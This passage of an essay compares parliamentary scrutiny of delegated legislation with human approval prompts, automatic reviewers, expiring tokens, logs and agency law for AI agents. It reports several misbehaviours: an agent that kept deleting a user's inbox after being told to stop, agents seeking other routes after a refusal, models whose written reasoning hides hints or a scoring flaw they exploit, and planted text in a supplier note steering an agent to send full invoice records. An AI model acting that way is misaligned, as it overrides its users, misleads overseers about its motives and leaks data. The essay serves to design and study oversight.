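| Procedure | If neither House acts | Share of instruments laid before Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Made negative | The regulations stay in force | About two-thirds |
| Draft negative | The minister can make the regulations after 40 days | Rare |
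| Draft affirmative | The minister can't make the regulations | 20–25% |
| Made affirmative | The regulations can take effect at once but lapse, usually after 28 or 40 days | Rare |

Ministers use the made affirmative procedure in emergencies, and used it for the coronavirus lockdown, according to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*. Some Acts instead require a strengthened procedure, in which the minister publishes a proposal, committees suggest changes, and the minister can revise the text before both Houses vote.

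The negative procedure works only if somebody objects in time. *Living on a prayer (motion)* (Vangimalla and West, 2022) counted 904 made negative instruments in the 2019–21 session. MPs tabled motions to annul 13 of them, and the Commons debated eight. Five of those debates came after the 40-day period for objections had ended, because the government controls the Commons timetable. The same problem arises if an AI agent says it will send an email at five o'clock unless its user objects, and the user is in a meeting until six.

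### How often Parliament refuses

Parliament rejected only 16 instruments between 1950 and June 2022, according to the Hansard Society. The Commons rejected eleven, the last in 1979, and the Lords rejected five. A 2018 UK Parliament committee report gives the same 16 rejections out of more than 169,000 instruments, or about 0.01%. In the years up to 2015, only about 1,200 of the 3,000 to 3,500 instruments made each year needed any scrutiny. If that share was typical, Parliament still rejected only about 0.03% of the instruments it could reject.

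An official list in Hansard (2002) gives 17 instruments and similar documents that failed in the Commons after 1945, including six that the government itself had proposed rejecting. Peers still try to block regulations. UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law rejected (House of Lords)* lists nine failed attempts, including two in 2025. Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026) records that in February 2026 the Lords voted 295 to 62 against stopping regulations on interference with key national infrastructure.

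In *Democracy Denied*, the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee concluded that Parliament's all-or-nothing choice is "firmly rooted in favour of 'all'". Peers can pass a motion of regret, but it has no legal effect. In 2021 they passed one on a set of coronavirus regulations by 221 votes to 211, and the regulations stood. The committee therefore wanted each Act to settle the main points of policy and leave only the detail to ministers. It also found that ministers avoided even this weak check by making what were in effect laws through guidance and protocols, which often never go before Parliament.

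### Permission prompts

An approval prompt for an AI agent resembles the draft affirmative procedure, since nothing happens until somebody agrees. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

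Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point switched them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

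Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with that reviewer. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. But that doesn't explain why they caught less as they saw more prompts, since they had just as little at stake at the start of a session.

### Whether a high approval rate is a bad sign

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because nearly all the requests may be sound. Suppose a share *d* of requests is harmful, and a reviewer refuses a share *c* of those and a share *f* of the harmless ones. The approval rate is then:

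1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*

If one request in a hundred is harmful and reviewers never refuse a harmless one, a reviewer who catches every harmful request approves 99% of all requests, and one who catches only 13.6% of the harmful requests approves 99.9%. Because these approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, a delegator needs to know *c*, the share of harmful requests the reviewer catches.

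Parliament's low number of rejections also has a more innocent explanation. Ministers can withdraw a faulty draft, correct it and resubmit it, which doesn't count as a rejection. The UK Parliament website shows one such withdrawal in January 2026 and another in June. A rare refusal can also have a large effect. In 2015 the government abandoned cuts to tax credits after the Lords voted to delay them, and ministers who remember that may draft more carefully. But the 2018 UK Parliament report concluded that without a genuine risk of defeat, Parliament was "doing little more than rubber-stamping".

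The length of debates gives that conclusion some support. Vangimalla and West found that the Commons spent a median of 20 minutes debating each affirmative instrument, which it has to debate, and 70 minutes on each negative one that it debated, which it does only if someone objects. Thirty-seven of the affirmative debates lasted ten minutes or less. Even a short debate on an uncontroversial instrument takes up time that MPs could have spent on one they objected to.

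In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, while comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause. But the study did not measure whether the agents' code had improved, which could also explain the rise in approvals. The drop in comments may partly result from that rise, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on.

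Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers know which requests people should refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The table compares their results for ordinary prompts with Anthropic's.

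| Study | People in this test | Requests to refuse | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 per session | 13.6% |

The studies differed in their tasks and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. But harmful requests are much rarer in an ordinary office than in the first two studies, so a delegator should probably expect results closer to Anthropic's.

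Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't.

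### Choosing what to send for approval

Every unnecessary prompt uses up attention that important ones need. A prompt is worth sending if *p* × *c* × *H* is greater than *t*, where *p* is the chance that the act is harmful, *c* is the chance that the approver catches it, *H* is the cost of the harm and *t* is the cost of the approver's time. If a payment has a 1% chance of being wrong, an error would lose £2,000 and the approver catches half of all errors, a prompt prevents an expected loss of £10. If opening a file has a one in 10,000 chance of causing £100 of harm, a prompt with the same catch rate prevents an expected loss of half a penny.

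The default-deny list is a good place to start when deciding which actions need approval, because those on it are hard to undo. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues had similar priorities. Almost two-thirds wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

Letting users write standing rules may not much reduce the number of decisions they make. In one part of Yan's study, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then stopped only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for people who approved every action individually. Almost 90% of the excess actions that went ahead did so because the participant approved them when asked.

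People may have relaxed because they thought their rules already covered the worst cases, though the study can't confirm this. A user might also welcome some of the excess actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be busy. A delegator who already knows the answer is no should choose "never" or withhold the permission.

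### What the approver needs to see

Many approval prompts show a technical command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports partly to this. For example, a prompt to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but the person who approves it authorises whatever the program does.

An accurate description of the next step can also mislead the approver. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Text planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice records into a file, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

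The researchers tested four screens, each with 20 people. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps cut it to 33%. The fourth screen contained the same facts as the third but connected the relevant steps to the proposed action in a single statement, and people who saw it approved 24%. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, but showing more information clearly helped overall.

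People take longer to decide with better screens. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the fourth screen. Approval of legitimate requests also fell from 92% to 86%. The delay and lost approvals are reasonable for a few payments a day, but not for hundreds of routine commands.

The facts on the screen should come from a separate record of the agent's actions, as they did in this design, because an agent influenced by planted text may describe its actions misleadingly. The screen should also show whether the action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends.

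### Batches, plans and automatic reviewers

A delegator can also require the agent to get approval for a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests, according to Anthropic. They are evidently reading the plans, but this doesn't prove that they would catch a harmful step, since people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. Once a plan is approved, software has to hold the agent to it, and the riskiest steps may still need their own approval.

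Batch approval suits similar items, such as thirty small payments, if the approver can remove one without refusing the rest. Parliament can't remove part of an ordinary statutory instrument and approve the rest. The Hansard Society has proposed letting MPs suggest changes before they approve an instrument, as PoliticsHome (2024) reports. An approval screen can easily go further and let a manager make the change directly, for example by cutting a £500 payment to £300.

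Confining an agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer, removes the need for many approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a reduction of 84% reported by Anthropic. Sandboxing works only if someone has set the boundary correctly.

An automatic reviewer can sort the remaining requests. Claude Code's reviewer is a separate model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has opened. This prevents the agent from explaining its way to an approval and keeps text planted in a document from reaching the reviewer directly. In tests described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined,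 the reviewer had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it treated an instruction to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Even with those error rates, the reviewer would make human approval much more useful. If an agent made 1,000 requests and ten were harmful, the reviewer would stop about eight of the harmful ones and about four harmless ones. If it passed all twelve to a person, about two-thirds of the requests the person saw would be harmful, instead of one in a hundred. About two harmful requests would still go through without the person seeing them.

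Parliament has a similar filter for regulations made under the 2018 Act on leaving the EU. By mid-November 2018, a Lords committee had looked at 61 instruments that ministers wanted to put through the negative procedure and had recommended a vote on six of them.

A filter doesn't help if the person then approves whatever it flags. In another part of Yan's study, an automatic reviewer referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The most dangerous actions should therefore not depend on an approval prompt. Claude Code's reviewer never approves sending secrets outside the organisation, and a user who wants to send them has to leave the mode that uses this reviewer or run the command personally.

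Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the automatic reviewer check the agent's actions when he is coding, but checks each action himself when the agent reviews other people's code.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents also look for another route after a refusal. Claude Code therefore hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

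### Signs that approval has stopped working

An approval within a second or two of the prompt is a warning sign. Adults read about four words a second, so a 60-word prompt takes about 15 seconds to read. Participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, and still let through 40% of the excess actions.

Short review times can be a sign of careless approval, but they have to be measured from when the approver opens the request. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours even as comments fell, probably because requests sat in a queue. Other signs of carelessness are long runs of approvals without a question and broad "always allow" rules. Yu and colleagues recommend taking a second look at long runs and rotating the reviewers.

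The most direct test is to plant a request that the reviewer should reject, as Anthropic did, with the action disabled so that a wrong approval does no damage. But a few tests prove little, because a reviewer who misses a quarter of harmful requests still has a 6% chance of catching ten in a row. The delegator should therefore repeat the tests, including late in the day, and tell reviewers about them.

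### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The UK's Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 lets the Home Secretary restrict where terrorism suspects live and whom they meet, even without a conviction. These powers expire every five years unless both Houses approve an order to continue them. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) lists the latest draft order.

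How well an expiry date limits a power depends on who can renew it. Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency like those behind the 2025 tariffs ends after a year unless the President publishes a notice to continue it. Presidents routinely do so, and one emergency has lasted more than forty years as a result.

Software can have the same weakness. An OAuth access token usually expires after a set time, often an hour or less, but the host may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without asking the user. A 15-minute access token with a refresh token that never expires is in effect a permanent grant. The refresh token needs an end date too, and a person should decide whether to extend it.

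Expiry is most useful against forgotten credentials. If PocketOS's token had lasted only a day, it would probably have expired before the agent found it. But a short lifetime doesn't help once an agent has a working token, because the agent can do the damage in seconds.

A token should last about as long as the task. A few minutes is enough for a single payment, while compiling a report might take a working day. Approvals should expire as well. If a manager approves a payment on Monday and the amount or the recipient changes on Tuesday, the agent should have to ask again.

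The made affirmative procedure is a good model for urgent acts that can be reversed. An agent that finds signs of a break-in could suspend an employee's account at once, and the software could restore the account after a few hours unless a person confirms the suspension.

### Taking a power back

For about fifty years, the US Congress included a legislative veto in many of the statutes that delegated power to officials. The veto let one or both Houses cancel an official's decision without the President's agreement. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the House overruled the judge. The Court held that the House's resolution changed people's legal rights, so, like a bill, it had to pass both Houses and go to the President.

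Justice White dissented because he thought the veto let Congress delegate power while keeping control of it. He pointed out that the ruling affected nearly 200 statutes. Under one of them, the National Emergencies Act, Congress can now end an emergency only by passing a resolution that the President can veto, as President Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border. White's worry was well founded, but a legislature can also use such a power carelessly. The House had blocked Chadha's suspension and five others without a debate or a recorded vote.

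A delegator should be able to stop an AI agent without its cooperation. Yan describes an agent that a safety researcher had told to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. Surapani and colleagues consider it essential to human control that people can intervene while an agent is working. The delegator should therefore be able to cancel the agent's access at the service or the authorization server, where the agent can't interfere.

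Cancelling a token may not take effect immediately. Some services check a token's signature and expiry date themselves, without checking with the authorization server whether it has been cancelled, so a cancelled token can keep working until it expires. An agent that makes a request every two seconds could make up to 1,800 more requests after a one-hour token is cancelled. Similarly, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act generally protects a bank that honours a cancelled power of attorney in good faith without knowing that it has ended. A service that checks every request with the server can refuse a cancelled token at once. It then depends on the server being available, which is worth accepting for payments and deletions.

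The delegator also has to cancel the refresh token, any tokens that sub-agents hold and any passwords or keys the agent has created. The delegator should practise this on a harmless task first, by withdrawing the agent's access halfway through and checking whether its next request fails.

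## Reviewing what was done and deciding who answers for it

Withdrawing an AI agent's permission stops it from doing more, but someone still has to decide whether its earlier acts were permitted, and who pays if they weren't. The reviewer may know less about the subject than the agent, which may have read hundreds of documents before acting. Judges have the same difficulty when reviewing government agencies, which employ engineers, economists and doctors.

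### How courts review experts

When US courts review an agency's decision, they check that the agency stayed within its power, gave its real reasons and considered the evidence. They don't usually decide whether it made the best choice.

Checking the limits of a power requires interpreting the statute that grants it. For forty years, US judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A federal agency had required owners of herring boats to pay for observers on board, although the statute did not expressly provide for this in their fishery. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. If the statute leaves a choice to the agency, judges check that the agency stayed within the limits of that choice and reasoned properly.

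Justice Kagan dissented because unclear statutes often raise technical questions, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein". Her objection is weaker for AI agents, because the person who wrote the grant can usually explain what they meant. An agent's own reading deserves little weight, since planted text may have influenced it. But a reviewer has no reason to redo choices that the grant left open, such as whether to book the 8:15 train or the 8:45.

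Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, a court has to judge an agency's decision "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency", however good the reasons its lawyers think of later. The case reached the Supreme Court twice. Managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, citing court rulings on managers' duties. In 1943 the Court found that those rulings did not support the decision, and it would not uphold the decision on other grounds. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result by relying on its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

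*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) arose after a safety agency scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Most manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach, so the agency doubted that the rule would do much good. All nine justices found the decision unlawful because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags. They could see this omission without being experts on car safety. Similarly, a manager who can't tell which of three insurance policies is best can still see that an AI agent opened only one of them.

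### Limited delegations to AI

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) proposes adapting these rules for AI systems that help govern other AI systems. Such a system, like an expert agency, may have expertise that its overseers lack and may not share their aims. Caputo therefore recommends delegating for specific, limited purposes and keeping some decisions for people, or at least under close human supervision. The system would also have to follow a set procedure, give reasons and respond to public comments.

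For example, an AI company has to decide how capable a model must be before the model needs a full safety evaluation. An AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. The company could also let an AI system assign its limited number of safety testers to different risks, as long as the system explained its choices and a person approved any large reassignment.

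Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and does not test it. The analysis suits ordinary office work fairly well, because a manager can check an agent's procedure without repeating its research. Public comment would be excessive for most office tasks, although staff could usefully point out errors in a rota that an agent drew up.

The proposal relies heavily on the requirement to give reasons. Caputo suggests that people could check an AI system more thoroughly than they can check officials by monitoring its written reasoning and studying its internal workings. Monitoring the written reasoning helps only if that reasoning reflects what led the system to act.

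### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Officials sometimes give false reasons too. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court blocked a census question about citizenship. The Commerce Secretary had said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question since taking office and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived.

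If a manager asks an AI agent why it cancelled an order last week, the agent will write a new answer from whatever record of the task it still has. *Chenery* excludes this kind of later justification. The host program can instead require the agent to record its reason before it acts, but that reason may also be wrong.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with a hint added, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1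 in 39%. In another test, models learned to pick wrong answers that earned points through a flaw in the scoring. They almost never mentioned the flaw, and sometimes wrote a false argument for the wrong answer.

Newer models may do better, and exam questions are unlike office work. But the results are a good reason not to treat an agent's explanation as proof of its motive.

The explanation is still useful if it contains facts that a reviewer can check. "The refund seemed appropriate" contains none, but "the client asked for a refund on 3 March, and the contract allows one within 30 days" refers to an email and a clause that the reviewer can look up. If both exist, the refund was justified even if something else prompted it. If the email doesn't exist, the reviewer has found a fault without needing to know what happened inside the model.

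A reviewer can also rerun an agent's decision, which a court can't do with an official's. The host needs a copy of everything the agent had read, and it has to disable the tools so that the rerun doesn't repeat any actions. Suppose the agent issues the refund in nine out of ten runs with the client's email, and in nine out of ten without it. The email then probably made little difference, whatever the agent wrote. The reviewer needs several runs because a model's output varies, and can't do the test once the developer withdraws the model. The test is worth doing after a serious mistake, but not for every refund.

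### What a log has to hold

A reviewer can do none of this without a good log. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how to authorise AI agents and proposed seven requirements:

- Every act is traceable through a verified chain to a person.
- The grant states which operations, resources, recipients, period and purpose it covers.
- Authority only narrows as one agent passes it to another.
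- The task limits how much information an agent may combine, as well as which tools it may use.
- Authority ends when the task does, and the delegator can withdraw it sooner.
- Software outside the model checks every tool call and can refuse it.
- The records resist tampering, lead back to a person and are complete enough to reconstruct what happened.

Only the last requirement is about logs, but a reviewer needs the log to check whether the other six were met. The table applies this to an example from the same review, a user asking for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday.

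| Question | What the log records | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted the power? | The user, and the organisation that set up the agent | The traveller, and the company that runs the service |
| For which task? | The original request and its limits | A flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, for at most $1,500 |
| Through which chain? | Each agent and what it passed on | The main agent gave a booking agent a search tool and a payment tool |
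| With which arguments? | The exact tool call | Charge $847 to the traveller's stored card and pay the airline |
| Was the grant still in force? | The time, and any earlier use or cancellation | Three minutes into the session, with no earlier payment |
| On what evidence? | What the agent had read | Search results with $847 as the lowest fare |
| Who or what allowed it? | The rule that the software applied, and any approval | The amount, destination and card matched the grant |

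If the traveller disputes the charge, a reviewer can see from the log that it was within the limit and that the agent chose the lowest fare it found. The reviewer can also see which searches the agent ran and judge whether it checked enough airlines. The log should include refused calls, because they can reveal an agent that keeps testing its limits.

Many organisations couldn't fill in the first row. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could, in every system they used, trace their agents' actions to a responsible person. An action taken with a valid credential that can't be traced to a person is especially troublesome because it looks legitimate.

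The requirement on combining information is the hardest to meet. The review found no mechanism that limits an agent's total use of information to what the task needs, so a reviewer can find excessive use only afterwards. If several agents work on one task, each should record the same task number so that a reviewer can connect their actions, such as one agent saving a salary summary and another emailing it to a stranger.

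The agent must not be able to edit its own log. A common protection is to link the entries. If *e*ₙ is the latest entry and *H* is a one-way function like the one in macaroons, the system calculates a code for each entry from the entry itself and the previous code:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Changing an old entry changes every later code, but someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all. The organisation should therefore regularly copy the latest code to a place that neither the agent nor its administrators can alter.

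Even in a perfect log, a digital signature can prove that a user's key approved a task, but not that the user understood and intended a particular result. Surapani and colleagues think no amount of cryptography can close this gap. They suggest asking a person before important acts, as the previous section described, or formally proving that an act falls within the original instruction.

A complete log also collects personal data in one place and makes an attractive target for thieves. The organisation should redact sensitive details, restrict who can read the log and decide when to delete it. Some organisations have to keep logs by law. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. That category includes some agents in areas such as employment and healthcare but leaves out many that do only narrow or preparatory tasks.

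Nobody can read every entry. If 1% of an agent's acts are faulty, a reviewer has to check 299 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty act, because the chance that all 299 are sound is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.05. Random checks are therefore a poor way to catch rare but serious faults. A sensible routine is to review every act on the default-deny list and a random sample of the rest.

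### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Suppose the review finds that an AI agent exceeded its permissions. When a human delegate does this, courts apply agency law, which governs people who act for others. Lawyers call the person who delegates the "principal" and the delegate the "agent".

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains the basic rules with a delivery example. Suppose you tell someone to send a document by courier for up to $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. Those instructions give your delegate actual authority. You didn't name a courier, so the delegate also has implied authority to choose one, because a delegate may do what they reasonably understand the task to require. If the post office charges $75 and UPS charges $95, choosing UPS because it seems more reliable is probably within that authority. If the delegate spends $150, they may have to pay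 the extra $50 themselves.

Implied authority is hard to apply to AI agents because what is reasonable depends on circumstances. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. An instruction to buy eggs probably implies getting a good price, but during a bird flu outbreak a shopper might have to choose between expensive eggs and none.

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a delegator may have to honour an unauthorised act if the delegator's own words or conduct led the other party to reasonably believe that the delegate had the power. Suppose a company appoints a purchasing manager and privately forbids orders above £5,000. A supplier who knows only the manager's job title accepts an order for £7,000. The company will usually have to pay, though it may be able to recover its loss from the manager. The result would be different if the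 supplier had known about the limit.

A user who tells an AI agent to spend no more than £50 sets a similar private limit. The shop may see only a logged-in account and a valid card. The US law firm FBT Gibbons describes an agent told to reorder "the usual" printer toner. The usual brand is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new shop and pays extra for overnight delivery. The order is below the spending limit, and the software's settings allow substitutes. The office manager says nobody authorised the purchase, while the shop points to a genuine account and a delivered product.

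It is unclear how a court would decide such a dispute. Apparent authority depends on what the delegator conveyed to the shop, but as FBT Gibbons notes, the signals may come mostly from the platform that runs the agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. That helps the shop but doesn't settle every argument about what the user had authorised. The user may also ask the card company to reverse the charge, but card companies' procedures mainly deal with stolen cards, not with agents that exceeded their authority.

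A delegator can reduce this risk by putting the limit where the other party will see it. A payment service can read the approved amount and recipient in a detailed OAuth request, but it does not see the agent's instructions. The delegator should also object quickly to an unauthorised purchase, because someone who knows what happened and keeps the goods may have approved the purchase after the event, which lawyers call ratification.

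### Whether agency law fits software

Legal scholars disagree about how far these rules can help with AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) uses them to identify the main problems. If someone tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online, agency law suggests asking whether the agent may use any website, when it must report back, and whether it may hire others. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, penalties and supervision, will work well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and on a huge scale. The article therefore calls for new technical and legal systems that make agents' activities visible and settle who is liable.

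Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to software engineering for ways to prevent them. For instance, a shop's programming interface can reject an order that breaks its rules. They consider this arguably stronger than the threat of a lawsuit against a human delegate. Their argument is persuasive for limits that software can express, but an interface couldn't have settled the dispute over the toner.

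Agency law also identifies a problem that software engineers have largely overlooked. A human delegate owes the delegator loyalty and may not profit secretly from the job. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, but buys it for $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the spending limit, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A reviewer could discover that offer if the log includes the search results.

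Critics object that software is not a legal agent because it can't make agreements, own property or lose a licence. A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a widely used summary of US law, similarly treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

*Agents Aren’t Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, adds that several parties influence what an AI agent does. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer builds a product around it, and the user gives it a task. The developer's instructions can override the user's. An agent loyal only to its user would be dangerous, because it would obey even illegal orders. The paper concludes that the company providing the service should count as the legal agent and take full responsibility. It also warns that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability and prevent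 group lawsuits.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, who keep influencing an agent while it supposedly acts for its user. Lee thinks current agency law can't deal properly with the developers' role, but that lawyers should adapt the law rather than abandon it.

The two sides are closer than they appear. Desai and Riedl also warn against applying agency law directly to software, and nobody in this debate proposes suing a model. The critics are right that the difficult question is which person or company should pay. Making the provider fully responsible would settle that question and give providers a strong incentive to build safer agents. But it seems too simple when the user gave the agent vague instructions and a card with no spending limit, or when several companies contributed to the harm. When PocketOS lost its database, for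 instance, the coding tool, the model, the cloud provider's broad token and PocketOS's own storage of that token all contributed.

A Canadian tribunal faced an easier case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website, so the tribunal did not have to divide responsibility between a user and a provider.

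### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user can permit an AI agent to act in an online account, but the website's owner may object. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for users. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day (2026), a law firm, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

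In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, relying on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures had used Facebook members' accounts with their permission and kept using them after Facebook told it to stop. An appeals court held that the members' permission was no longer enough.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the injunction. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the judges examined how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches Amazon's pages itself. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law.

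McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. The court did not decide that a user's permission always overrides a website's objection. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published the article, asks whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves. He also notes that if a provider does more of the work, a court might treat it as the one gaining access.

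In September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then returned to the district court and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling depends on how Perplexity's assistant works. Amazon has also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store.

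A user should read a website's terms before letting an agent use an account there. Users can't give an agent rights they don't have, and if the terms forbid agents, the website may enforce them against the user.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose protecting an agent's access to websites only if it meets certain standards. For instance, the user must have authorised the agent and be able to withdraw that authorisation, and the agent must keep records and limit how many requests it makes. This is a compromise between two rules that cause problems in their economic model. Letting websites ban any agent discourages people from developing useful ones, while giving users an unconditional right to bring agents leaves others to bear some of the security and privacy harms. Their simulations favour the compromise, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate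 the effects in a real dispute. The proposal also needs a certifying body that both websites and AI companies trust.

### A delegate that cannot pay

The outcome in the courier example is fair to the delegator because the human delegate can repay the extra $50. An AI agent has no money, so the loss falls on the user, the provider, the shop or whoever else a contract or court makes responsible. An agent also does not fear losing its job or reputation. A delegator who gives a bookkeeper access to £50,000 relies partly on the bookkeeper's fear of prison, and has to replace that deterrent when an AI agent does the work.

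The main replacement for recovering losses afterwards is a limit that software enforces beforehand. The limit should be no higher than the loss the delegator could bear if it recovered nothing. A company that can afford to lose only £500 to a mistaken order shouldn't give the agent a card with a £5,000 limit in the hope of suing someone later.

A company can also use its contract with the provider to settle who pays when the agent exceeds written limits, how much they pay and who has to supply the logs. A large customer may be able to negotiate these terms, but most individuals can't, so they have to rely on consumer law, their card company's refund rules and a low spending limit.

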